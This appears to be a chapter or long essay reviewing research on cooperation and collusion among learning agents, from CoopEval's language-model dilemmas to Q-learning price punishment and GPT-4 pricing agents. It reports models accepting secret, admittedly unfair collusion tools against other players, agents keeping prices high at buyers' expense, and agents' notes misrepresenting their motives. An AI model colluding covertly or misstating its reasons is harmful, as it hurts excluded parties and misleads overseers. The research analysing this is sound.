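Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval to test which of these arrangements work for language-model agents in four dilemmas. In their prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the partner 2. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pot, which grows by half and is split equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. If they differ, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other player gets the lower number minus 2, so each has a reason to go just below the other. In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to hand over while a second player decides whether to share the returns.

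The researchers tested GPT-4o from May 2024 and five more recent set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and removed the names of the games and moves so that it couldn't just recall the textbook answer. Every model played every other, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

In single-round games, the recent models nearly always defected. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it contributed about one time in five. Earlier work had suggested that reasoning was the cause. *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed in language models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that models built for stronger reasoning cooperate less, and *Corrupted by reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) found that such models become free-riders in public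 goods games. In CoopEval, though, recent models without step-by-step reasoning defected as well. Defecting is also the correct choice for an agent that has been told to maximise its points and will never meet its partner again. We can therefore infer little from this result about whether the models are selfish by nature, but it does mean a designer can't rely on their goodwill.

Tewolde and colleagues then added the arrangements one at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners every round, and each saw either its current partner's recent record or that record plus the records of the partner's earlier partners.

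A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone can read. A useful plan is to cooperate if everybody delegates and defect otherwise. A contract changes the payoffs through side payments. For example, if a player who defects against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma has to hand over 2 points, that player earns 1 instead of the 2 that cooperating would have earned. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which one to use.

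The researchers proved that all four arrangements can support full cooperation among rational players, though those that rely on further rounds need a high enough chance of them. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each arrangement. The scores below run from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. The figures for single games are converted from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

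| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
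| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows what happens if users switch from models that earn less to models that earn more. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the shares of the more successful ones grow over 1,000 steps. With no arrangement in place, this drove out GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediators or contracts, it drove out the models that cooperated badly, and cooperation became almost complete. This is encouraging, but all six were general-purpose models, and none was built to exploit the others. The researchers leave that test for later work.

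### What happened when partners changed

Reputation did much worse than repetition, apparently because the models punished bad records but didn't reward good ones. They defected 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, so an agent had little to gain from building a good reputation. Under reputation, the models mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions in 58% of their explanations and never mentioned reciprocity.

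Giving the agents the fuller record that standing requires lowered the average score from 0.32 to 0.23. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the models find some arrangements easier to understand than others. A contract states how the payoffs change, and a mediator leaves the agent with one decision, whether to delegate. Under reputation, the agent has to interpret a history and guess what it predicts. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to these particular designs. His team's version of reputation gave the agents no way to agree on what counts as good conduct, and another version might do better.

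Odder still, the models did not reliably cooperate more when another round was more likely. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance of another round from 70% to 80% to 90%. Under repetition this made no consistent difference, with average payoffs of 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 on a scale where universal defection gives 1 and full cooperation gives 2. Under reputation with the simple record, payoffs fell from 1.54 to 1.41 to 1.32. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, experienced people clearly cooperated more when another round was more likely.

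This fits poorly with the idea that the models cooperate because they have calculated what later rounds are worth. They may instead recognise a repeated game and play it the way people usually recommend. The test can't show which explanation is right, because the threshold for sustaining cooperation in this game is a 50% chance of another round, and all three settings were above it. Testing a chance of 20% or 30% would show whether the models stop cooperating when later rounds are too unlikely to support it.

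### The same methods used against outsiders

Tewolde and colleagues describe the traveler's dilemma as a story about two sellers. Each number is a price, the seller with the lower price takes more of the market, and the cooperative outcome is for both to charge the maximum. The game has no buyers, so CoopEval counts a high price as a success. Repetition raised the score in this game from 0.06 to 0.36, and mediators raised it to 0.67. A mediator that charges 5 for both sellers whenever both delegate helps them cooperate, but it would be a cartel to anyone who had to buy from them. The models saw only numbers and payoffs, so the scores don't show whether they would have acted differently if told about buyers. Tewolde accepts the general point and says that people evaluating cooperation should consider who benefits from it and who is harmed by it.

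Sellers who rarely meet the same rival twice can use reputation to keep prices high. Suppose the sellers from the running example move between towns and face a different rival each round. If a rival knows that a seller has ever undercut a price of 60, the rival charges 20 and the offender earns nothing. If each rival knows with probability *q*, an offender makes almost 1,600 at first and then an average of 1,600 × (1 − *q*) per round. A seller who keeps to 60 makes 800 every round. By the same comparison as before, sellers gain nothing from undercutting if δ × *q* is at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, rivals need to know an offender's record about 56% of the time. Buyers in every town lose as much per round as they did when the same two sellers kept meeting.

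A public archive of past prices would bring *q* close to 1. It would also show whether a seller who once charged 20 was cheating or punishing a cheat, which is the information that standing requires. CoopEval suggests that the models it tested would have trouble using this information. In the traveler's dilemma, they scored lower with either form of reputation than with no arrangement. Price experiments with language models mostly keep the same sellers together, so they test direct reciprocity rather than reputation.

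Two agents can also use reciprocity to beat the other agents. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied a card game called Liar's Bar, in which four players lay cards face down and say what they are, truthfully or not. The next player can challenge the claim, and whoever loses the challenge risks elimination. The researchers offered a model either a private channel to one other player or private strategic advice for the two of them, and openly described the tool as secret and unfair to the others. The model could refuse, and the tool worked only if the chosen partner also accepted.

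Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools, a private channel and advice, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, refused the tools when they were described as unfair but often accepted them when the description was neutral. With the neutral description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the private channel every time and the advice 49% of the time. Four newer models varied widely when the tools were described as unfair, from Claude Sonnet 5, which always refused, to Claude Opus 5, which always took the channel and never the advice. All four took the channel every time when the description was neutral. A model's refusal of something labelled unfair is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse the same thing without the label.

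Zeng and Rudzicz also had four small models keep playing with the tools. Pairs with a private channel used it to trade favours. About 74% of their messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner's plays, and the rate at which they challenged other players' claims fell from 98% to 31%. Their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. The other two players' scores hardly changed, but their chance of winning fell. In a second game, Cleanup, where players gather apples and can briefly freeze each other, the outsiders' average score fell from 5.5 to 0.3, but the partners' scores did not rise. Neither game shows a straightforward transfer of points from outsiders to partners. These figures come from only three runs of each condition.

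Some models defended their choice by appealing to reciprocity. Zeng and Rudzicz collected 40 explanations from GPT-4.1 for accepting a tool. Ten argued that other players might get the same advantage later, while all 40 mentioned winning or survival and 36 admitted that the tool was unfair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected the argument about other players in 6 of its 40 refusals. These counts come from searches for set phrases, so they may miss some cases, but reciprocity looks more like an extra excuse than the main motive. GPT-4.1's argument also differs from tit-for-tat, because the other players had done nothing yet and GPT-4.1 was proposing to defect first because somebody else might do so later.

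## Do pricing algorithms learn to punish rivals who cut prices?

Unlike tit-for-tat, which has a built-in response, a Q-learner starts with no rule for responding to a rival and no reason to expect the rival to respond, so it has to learn both from its own profits. After each round, it updates one estimate in its table. The new estimate gives 85% weight to the old one and 15% (the learning rate) to the sum of the profit just earned and 0.95 times the highest estimate in the new row.

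Take Harrington's two-price market, where the firms earn 4 each at the high price and 2 each at the low price, and a firm that undercuts earns 6. With a δ of 0.95, earning 4 forever is worth 80 and earning 2 forever is worth 40. Suppose both firms charged the high price last round, and in that row the program's estimates are 70 for charging high again and 72 for charging low. It picks the low price and earns 6. That takes it to the row for "I charged low and my rival charged high", where its best estimate is 50. The new estimate for undercutting is

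0.85 × 72 + 0.15 × (6 + 0.95 × 50) = 69.2.

Charging the high price now has the higher estimate, at 70, so the program will keep its price high the next time it reaches that row. The estimate for undercutting is lower because of the 50, the number in the row that follows a price cut. That number is low because the rival usually charged the low price after earlier undercutting, and this low number is how a Q-learner represents a threat. If the rival had tended to let undercutting pass, the number might have been 80, the estimate for undercutting would have risen to 73.5, and the program would have kept undercutting.

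### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether two Q-learners would develop such threats. The sellers offered similar but not identical products, so the one that charged more lost only some of its customers. Each unit cost 1 to make. The one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Each Q-learner chose among 15 prices spanning slightly more than that range.

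The programs chose prices at random at first and did so less often over time. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the chance of a random price was 67% after 100,000 rounds and under 2% after a million. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs of programs in each setting and stopped a pair once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 rounds.

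The profit index (Δ) measures where profits lie between the one-shot equilibrium, at 0, and full monopoly, at 1. It ended between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination of learning rate and experimentation tested, and averaged 0.85 in the main setting. It was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

Profits like these don't show why neither seller undercut the other, so Calvano and colleagues took trained pairs, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their tables again. In one common case, where both sellers had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by lowering its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and in most cases the price war ended in five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the price-cutter's discounted profits by 3–4% on average. Across all pairs, cutting to the price that earned the most in the short run was unprofitable in more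 than 95% of cases.

Two further results support the idea that these were punishments. After a small forced cut, both sellers went lower still in the next round, which would be odd if prices were simply drifting back to where they had been. The profit index also fell close to competitive levels when punishment could not work. It was only 0.16 when δ was 0.35, and it was also low when the programs had no memory of past prices. (Up to 0.12 can come from the spacing of the available prices alone.)

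The rival's response depended little on what had triggered it, though. In the case above, the rival dropped its price by about 13% whatever the size of the cut. In a pair that Calvano and colleagues mapped in full, almost any departure from the settled prices led to low prices, which then rose again, even if both sellers had changed their prices. This helps explain why Lopes de Moraes and De Losso got the same sequence after forcing a price *up*. A price war that follows any disturbance can still deter undercutting if it costs the cheater enough.

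The two experiments disagree about how much a program could gain by changing its strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso put the average gain from the best departure at 17.5%, while Calvano and colleagues found that the programs typically gave up less than 0.5% by not playing the best response to their rival, and never more than 1.2% on average in any setting. In about half the pairs in Calvano and colleagues' main setting, both programs were playing best responses. Differences in how widely the programs experimented may explain part of the disagreement, but hardly all of it.

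### Taking turns

*Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Klein, 2021) had sellers take turns because, in practice, two programs are unlikely to change their prices at the same moment. Each price stayed in place for two rounds, and each program based its choice only on its rival's current price. The update therefore counted profit in this round, profit in the next round after the rival had moved (multiplied by δ), and the best estimate of profit after that (multiplied by δ²).

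When the programs had only a few prices to choose from, they often settled on a high price, which they sustained by punishing price cuts. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles. The sellers slightly undercut each other until prices were low, then one raised its price sharply and the undercutting started again. Petrol prices in many places show a similar pattern. The programs' cycles were generally not equilibria, so at least one program could have done better by playing differently. Average prices were still above the competitive benchmark in Klein's model, which itself allows for some cycling.

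Klein traces the debate over algorithmic collusion to legal work by Mehra (2016) and by Ezrachi and Stucke (2016, 2017), who warned that software might learn by itself to keep prices high without breaking the law. These two sets of simulations showed how that could happen, but they don't settle the debate, because later work has found several ways for learning programs to reach high prices without threatening to punish rivals who cut theirs.

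### High prices from poor learning

In an early study, Waltman and Kaymak (2008) examined Q-learners that chose quantities instead of prices. The programs held back output, as colluding firms would, but Calvano and colleagues point out that they held back even more when they had no memory and took no account of the future. Such programs can't punish a rival or be deterred by the threat of punishment, so low output alone doesn't show that programs have learned to punish.

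*Artificial Collusion*, a critique of these simulations, argues that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria too slowly to be useful to a firm. With middling settings, Calvano and colleagues' programs took an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would be 97 years if they changed prices every hour, or about 19 months if they changed them every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a firm would have to tolerate a lot of random pricing in the meantime. *Artificial Collusion* also objects that the simulations commit both competitors to the same algorithm from the start.

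In *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied programs that bought, stored and sold energy. They argued that outcomes that look collusive may come from too little experimentation. A program that stops experimenting too soon can settle on a poor choice because it never properly tried the better one. In that case, high prices are a sign of an unsophisticated learner, and more experimentation should lower them.

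*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) works out how two learners can make this kind of mistake together. In its example, Alice and Bob each have 2 dollars and choose whether to put them into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor of *g*, and they split it equally. If *g* is 1.8, each gets 3.60 dollars if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets 1.80 and the other gets 3.80. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which investing is cooperation.

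Alice and Bob use Q-learners with no memory, so each has only two estimates, one for investing and one for keeping the money. Neither program can respond to what the other did last round. They nevertheless cooperate most of the time when *g* is high, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing stays high. Now and then one of them experiments by keeping its money and earns 3.80, which pushes up the estimate for keeping.
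2. Eventually that estimate becomes the higher of the two for one program, which starts keeping its money. Investing alone pays badly, so the other soon does the same.
3. Both now earn only 2, and because they keep their money in nearly every round, the estimate for keeping falls fast.
4. They rarely try investing in this phase, so its estimate has barely changed since the time when both were doing it. It soon looks better again, and both go back to investing at nearly the same time.

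Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The programs experiment independently, but each one's payoffs depend on what the other does, so their estimates rise and fall together. In a smoothed version of the model, programs that start with the same estimates can keep cooperating if the chance of a random move is below 1 − √((2 − *g*)/*g*). This threshold is about 67% when *g* is 1.8 and about 18% when *g* is 1.2. Above it, both programs always end up with a higher estimated payoff for keeping their money.

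The trap depends on the program updating one estimate much more often than the other, so updating both at the same rate removes it. A pricing program can do this if it has enough information about demand to calculate, after each round, what every other price would have earned. In *Artificial intelligence, algorithm design, and pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that programs that learned only from the price they had charged settled on much higher prices than programs of this kind. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling can sustain high prices in that market without punishment.

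Programs can also make mistakes because they ignore competitors. Klein describes work by Hansen, Misra and Pai in which each seller's program tried the prices that looked most promising, without tracking the rival. When there was little noise in demand, the same prices looked promising to both programs, so they tried them at the same time. Neither learned how much it could gain by undercutting, because the other's price had usually moved along with its own.

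### High prices from good learning

*Algorithmic collusion without threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) showed that prices can be high without either a threat or a mistake. High prices that come from mistakes are less worrying, since firms have a reason to replace the faulty software. In the paper's model, one seller uses a program that learns well, in the sense that over a long run no single fixed price would have earned the seller noticeably more. The other seller knows this and chooses its own prices accordingly.

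In the running example, where the good costs 20 and the monopoly price is 60, the planner can draw its price at random from fixed odds, charging just over 60 in about 37% of rounds and between 28 and 60 in the rest. If it charged 60 every round, the learner would settle slightly below and take every sale. The planner can choose the odds so that the learner would make about 589 per round at any price from 28 to 60, then adjust them very slightly so that 60 is the learner's best choice. The learner then makes the sales when the planner's price is above 60, and the planner makes them in the other rounds. Each earns about 589 per round, for a total of nearly 1,180, compared with 1,600 under monopoly and nothing at the one-shot equilibrium.

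The planner's prices don't depend on anything the learner does, so they contain no threat. The learner has no better price to move to. The planner has a reason not to charge 59 every round, because the learner would then lower its price too. But any competent seller adapts to a cheaper rival this way, and counting it as a threat would make most ordinary competition a threat as well.

Threats and learning errors can also both lead to collusion, but in different conditions. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a financial market in which Q-learners traded on private information. The traders make more together if each trades cautiously, because aggressive trading reveals their information through the price. When prices were clear enough to reveal aggressive trading, the programs learned to punish it, much like the cartel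 in Green and Porter's model. In noisier markets, they became cautious because of a bias in how they learn. A program that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck stops making such trades, so it never corrects its mistake. If good luck makes a trade look better than it is, the program keeps making it and soon corrects the error. All the traders become cautious because they share this bias.

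### Telling threats from mistakes

In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano and colleagues accepted that learning programs sometimes reach high prices where collusion is impossible by design or could not be an equilibrium. They called this spurious collusion. How much programs experiment, and in what way, determines whether they learn genuine collusion instead. This partly answers Abada and Lambin, because too little experimentation can explain some high prices but not all of them.

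Calvano and colleagues had argued in their earlier experiment that firms would quickly drop a program that performed badly, so the authorities should worry only about high prices that persist when programs play well. This assumes a firm can tell when its program is missing a chance to earn more. A firm whose profits are well above the competitive level may see no reason to check, and buyers pay the same high price whether or not its program is playing well.

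A test that forces one seller to cut its price overstates punishment if it counts the rival's whole response as punishment. When sellers offer similar products, a seller with no interest in punishing a rival will still lower its price somewhat after the rival does, because its most profitable price for a single round has fallen. In Calvano and colleagues' market, the best single-round response to a rival's small cut from the monopoly price is a cut about 36% as large.

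### Fixed and changing partners

*Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports a September 2026 experiment that measured the response with that correction. Earlier pricing simulations had kept the same sellers together throughout. Arslan and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if the platform that decides who competes with whom kept changing the pairs.

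The experiment used the same market with 33 prices. Each agent had a small language model attached to a Q-learning table, but the table set the price and the language model could almost never override it. Four agents traded in 16 markets at once. In half the runs each agent kept the same partner, and in the other half the pairs changed at random about every 50 rounds. The runs also differed in whether agents could see their rival's last price and whether they could send messages. Each of the eight combinations had five runs, for a total of 40, and each run lasted 8,000 rounds.

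They registered their main hypotheses and analysis before the runs that tested them. This prevents researchers from searching through their results for whatever looks impressive and then presenting it as the question they had asked. The registration is still under embargo, so outsiders can't yet compare it with the paper. Some of the most interesting findings come from analyses that were not in the plan:

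| Finding | Registered in advance? | Estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the same partner raises Δ, averaged over training | Yes, main test | +0.27 (0.20 to 0.35) |
| Keeping the same partner increases punishment, after the correction | Yes | +1.5 (−1.5 to 4.8), inconclusive |
| Δ falls when trained partners are separated and paired with others | Yes | −0.18 (−0.28 to −0.08) |
| Effect on Δ at the end of training, rival's price hidden | No | +0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) |
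| Effect on Δ at the end of training, rival's price visible | No | +0.15 (−0.13 to 0.46) |
| Effect on average Δ with plain Q-learners, 25 further sets of runs | No | +0.31 (0.27 to 0.34) |

Each of the 20 runs with fixed partners had a higher profit index than the matching run with changing partners. When agents could see their rival's price, much of this difference came from how fast prices rose, and by the end of the runs the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

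Agents with fixed partners still earned more than agents with changing partners when neither group could see a rival's price. Without that price in its table, an agent could not respond to a cut, so punishment was impossible. Average profits started at 0.39 of the way to the monopoly level in both groups, then rose to 0.53 with fixed partners and fell to 0.23 with changing ones. At 80% of the starting points that the researchers tested for fixed pairs, an agent could have gained immediately by cutting its price if its rival did not respond. These prices were therefore mostly not equilibria, and agents stayed at them because they had not learned that undercutting would be profitable.

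A longer simulation makes it less likely that this was temporary. Arslan and colleagues ran the Q-learning part of the agent for a million rounds with hidden prices. Fixed partners ended with an average profit index of 0.65, while agents with changing partners ended close to the one-shot equilibrium. The fixed partners' result is hard to reconcile with Calvano and colleagues' finding that programs without memory priced almost competitively. The agents here had slightly more information, with four possible situations in the table instead of one, and many more prices to choose from, but nobody has shown which difference matters.

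### Correcting for ordinary responses

To measure punishment, Arslan and colleagues stopped the learning, let each pair of agents settle, and then ran the market forward twice from the same point. They left one run undisturbed and, in the other, forced one agent to charge four price steps less than its rival. They added up how much lower the rival's price was in the second run than in the first over the next 25 rounds. They then subtracted the amount a seller would have lowered its price if it had chosen the best single-round response to the same prices.

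For fixed partners who could see each other's prices but could not exchange messages, the total response was 7.0 (in price steps multiplied by rounds). Subtracting the ordinary response of 3.4 leaves a score of 3.6, which may be punishment. For changing partners with visible prices and messages, the total was 5.2, but the ordinary response would have been 7.2, so the score was −2.0. A seller that only responds slowly should score about zero, because the correction compares totals over the whole period.

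The corrected measure subtracts the ordinary response even when the rival could not detect the forced cut and so never responded, which pushes the score down. This happened in 43% of the tests with visible prices, because the table sorted prices into four broad groups and the cut left the agent in the same group as before. The test also had only about an even chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers thought worth finding. Its result was inconclusive, so it remains unclear whether keeping the same partner encourages punishment.

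### Was it coupling?

Spontaneous coupling predicts high prices even when punishment is impossible, and Arslan and colleagues tested this explanation in further runs outside their registered plan. Coupling should make no difference with only two agents, because reshuffling them produces the same pair. As predicted, the effect disappeared with plain Q-learners. It also disappeared, or turned very slightly negative, with programs that update the estimates for every price at once, as in the work of Asker and colleagues. However, those programs still priced well above the one-shot equilibrium, which Arslan and colleagues had not expected.

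If two partners' estimates drift together, their tables should become more alike than those of agents who never met. Partners' tables did become more alike, most strongly when prices were hidden, but in a larger set of runs about half the similarity also appeared between agents who had never met. Most of the same results would also fit if an agent that meets several partners learns the best response to all of them taken together, which could be a lower price. Giving each agent about three permanent partners raised profits by only 0.05 over constant reshuffling (with an interval that included zero), compared with 0.23 for one permanent partner, which is consistent with both explanations. About half of the predictions held, so this coupling of estimates is a plausible but unproven cause of the high prices.

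Arslan and colleagues also had language models set prices from written instructions, without the table or further training. When the instructions left out the rival's price, two sizes of Qwen2.5 charged more with a fixed partner than with changing partners. Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B charged high prices whether or not their partners changed. The effect of keeping the same partner may therefore not extend to language-model agents in general.

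### German petrol stations

In a real market, researchers usually can't force a price cut or see how the software works. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic pricing and competition*, compared German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so the researchers inferred this from abrupt changes in how a station set its prices. They also had to account for the fact that stations may have adopted the software in response to changes that would have affected their margins anyway.

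Margins rose after adoption only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by an average of 28%, according to the 2020 version of the study, which Klein cites. The increase came gradually, as it would if the programs were learning.

The contrast between one adopter and two is the most informative part. If the software had simply been better at predicting demand, a station should have gained from adopting it alone, and so should a station with no competitors. The result suggests that the increase came from the way the programs affected each other, but it doesn't show that they punished price cuts. Programs that influenced each other's learning without punishing price cuts would also need two adopters and some time to produce the increase, and two stations using the same supplier might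 have received similar prices for other reasons.

The petrol evidence therefore fits more than one mechanism, and the simulations show how these differ. With a threat, a seller keeps its price up because of what its rival would do in later rounds, so the outcome depends on δ and on whether the rival can see a cut. With coupling, a seller keeps its price up because of the two sellers' past interactions. Future rounds play no part, so even a program that considers only the present round can end up charging high prices. Both mechanisms require the same sellers to keep meeting, so an observer who sees only high prices and familiar rivals can't tell them apart. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' model, the planner and the learner also reach high prices through repeated dealing, but the cause is that one seller takes advantage of how the other learns, not that either fears retaliation.

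## What do language-model agents do when they set prices?

Language-model agents don't need the long training that makes Q-learners impractical for most firms, so a firm could use one immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether two such agents would also end up charging high prices. They have since extended the study, most recently in August 2026.

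### Two sellers, 300 rounds

The experiment used the same market in which Calvano and colleagues tested their Q-learners. Two agents each set prices for their own firm over 300 rounds. Both ran on GPT-4, which the researchers chose because it did best at the simpler task of setting prices as the only seller in a market. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three test runs of that task, while four other models never found it.

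Each round, the agent received its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, both sellers' prices over the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It wasn't given the demand formula or told whether its rival was a program. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent also received the plans file and the insights file it had written the round before. It then wrote down its thoughts, rewrote both files and named a price. The agents couldn't message each other, so any collusion had to be tacit.

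Fish and colleagues told every agent that its main goal was to maximise its user's profit in the long run. They then added one of two endings to the prompt, both encouraging the agent to explore different strategies. In the first, the profit prompt, they repeated that profit came first and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". In the second, the sales prompt, they suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data and pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually increases sales. They did not mention retaliation, price wars or working with the rival in either prompt.

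The experiment ran each prompt 21 times, and prices ended above the one-shot equilibrium under both. Under the profit prompt, prices were substantially higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The table gives averages over the last 50 rounds for the other versions of the experiment, with the profit index calculated from the average profits.

| Agents | Runs | Price | Profit per seller | Profit index (Δ) |
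|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot equilibrium | – | 1.47 | 22.29 | 0 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt | 21 | 1.69 | 28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, sales prompt, earlier profit preferred | 12 | 1.69 | 28.25 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 21 | 1.79 | 27.19 | 0.43 |
| Monopoly | – | 1.92 | 33.75 | 1 |

Even under the sales prompt, buyers paid about 15% more than in the one-shot equilibrium. GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, also charged high prices, but less successfully than GPT-4 had with the same prompt. If both sellers had charged 1.79 in every round, each would have earned about 32.5. They earned only 27.19 on average, so in some runs their prices must have been far apart or so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits.

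Prices also stayed high when demand varied randomly and when the two products differed in quality. When one agent had the profit prompt and the other had the sales prompt, both charged more than the one-shot equilibrium price, but the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more than its rival. Agents with the profit prompt charged less against a rival with the sales prompt than against each other, so a firm would not necessarily gain by switching to the sales prompt.

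In the third row of the table, Fish and colleagues told the agents that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. This made almost no difference to prices, though one might expect it to lower them if the agents were holding back for the sake of later rounds. But the instruction is true of any seller with a δ below 1. In this market, a seller who undercuts the monopoly price can earn about 41 for one round instead of 34, so under permanent punishment a δ of about 0.39 is enough to deter undercutting. An agent could therefore follow the instruction and still be patient enough to keep the price up.

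### Why the wording mattered

One possible reason the two prompts led to different results is that only the sales prompt mentions that lower prices sell more. Fish and colleagues checked this by asking fresh agents with each prompt whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. All 20 answers under each prompt were yes, so the agents with the profit prompt did not lack this information.

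The prompts also differ in how strongly they encourage experiments. An agent must try undercutting to discover that it raises profit from 34 to 41. The sales prompt encourages risky tests and discourages settling on a strategy too early, while the profit prompt discourages anything that might reduce profit. Some of the difference may therefore come from too little experimentation rather than from expecting the rival to retaliate. Abada and Lambin also suspected too little experimentation in their energy-trading programs.

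The agents' written plans are consistent with this. The researchers sorted sentences from the plans into 20 groups by meaning. Plans about undercutting and exploring were more common under the sales prompt, while plans about keeping prices in a profitable range were more common under the profit prompt.

### Reading motives from the agents' notes

Fish and colleagues argue that the agents kept prices high partly because they were concerned about price wars. Part of their evidence is that 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans contained "price war" or "pricing war". About 60% of those came from agents with the profit prompt.

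An agent that mentions a price war might be planning to start one or trying to avoid one. To distinguish these cases, the researchers used a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to typical sentences about avoiding a price war than to typical sentences about starting one. The method also classified all 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of these had been used to define the two categories.

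Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices by changing the notes. They went back to rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs, or about 9% of the distance between the one-shot and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the insights, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

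This is good evidence that the agents act on their written plans, but weaker evidence about why prices were high in the original runs, where fewer than 3 sentences in 1,000 mentioned a price war. The implanted sentence raised prices by 0.058 under the sales prompt but only 0.020 under the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues infer that agents with the profit prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars without writing it down. But the effect would also be smaller if these agents' prices were already higher and had less room to rise.

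Fish and colleagues also measured how the agents responded to each other's prices after round 100. Under the profit prompt, if the rival had charged 0.10 less in the previous round, the agent charged about 0.01 less, and part of this reduction carried over into later rounds. Under the sales prompt, it charged only about 0.002 less. They describe the pattern as consistent with the agents rewarding and punishing each other's prices, more strongly under the profit prompt.

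This response, about 10% of the rival's cut, is weaker than the roughly 36% that ordinary competition would produce near the monopoly price. It is also too weak to deter a well-informed seller, who by a rough calculation would gain about 7.4 immediately from undercutting the monopoly price for one round and lose about 2.6 over all later rounds. The agents may respond more sharply to a large cut than to the small price changes that make up most of these data. A forced price cut like the one Calvano and colleagues used could test this. The agents may also avoid undercutting because they wrongly expect a price war, in which case concern about retaliation would affect their prices even though little retaliation would occur.

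The notes can also mislead in other ways. One of the 20 groups of sentences consisted of plans to look into cutting production costs, which the agents had no power to change. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith and still end up with prices like those in the experiment.

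### Auctions and divided markets

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. If two bidders value an item equally, competition should push both bids up to about that value and leave neither with a profit. If both bid well below it, the auctioneer earns less.

Fish and colleagues ran 24 such auction series of 300 rounds each, again with two prompts and no messages. When agents were reminded that higher bids win more often, they bid close to the item's full value and each earned 0.6% of it per round on average. When they were reminded that winning with a lower bid means a higher profit, they each earned 11.5%. The auctioneer therefore received about 99% of the item's value in the first case and 77% in the second. In the pricing experiment, prices were too high with either prompt, but in the auctions, revenue was well below the item's value only with the second prompt.

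Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) studies two firms that could both make products A and B. In the main version, one firm could make A for 40 and B for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms chose quantities, and the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity. Each of six models played against a copy of itself for 50 rounds, without messages and without knowing when the game would end.

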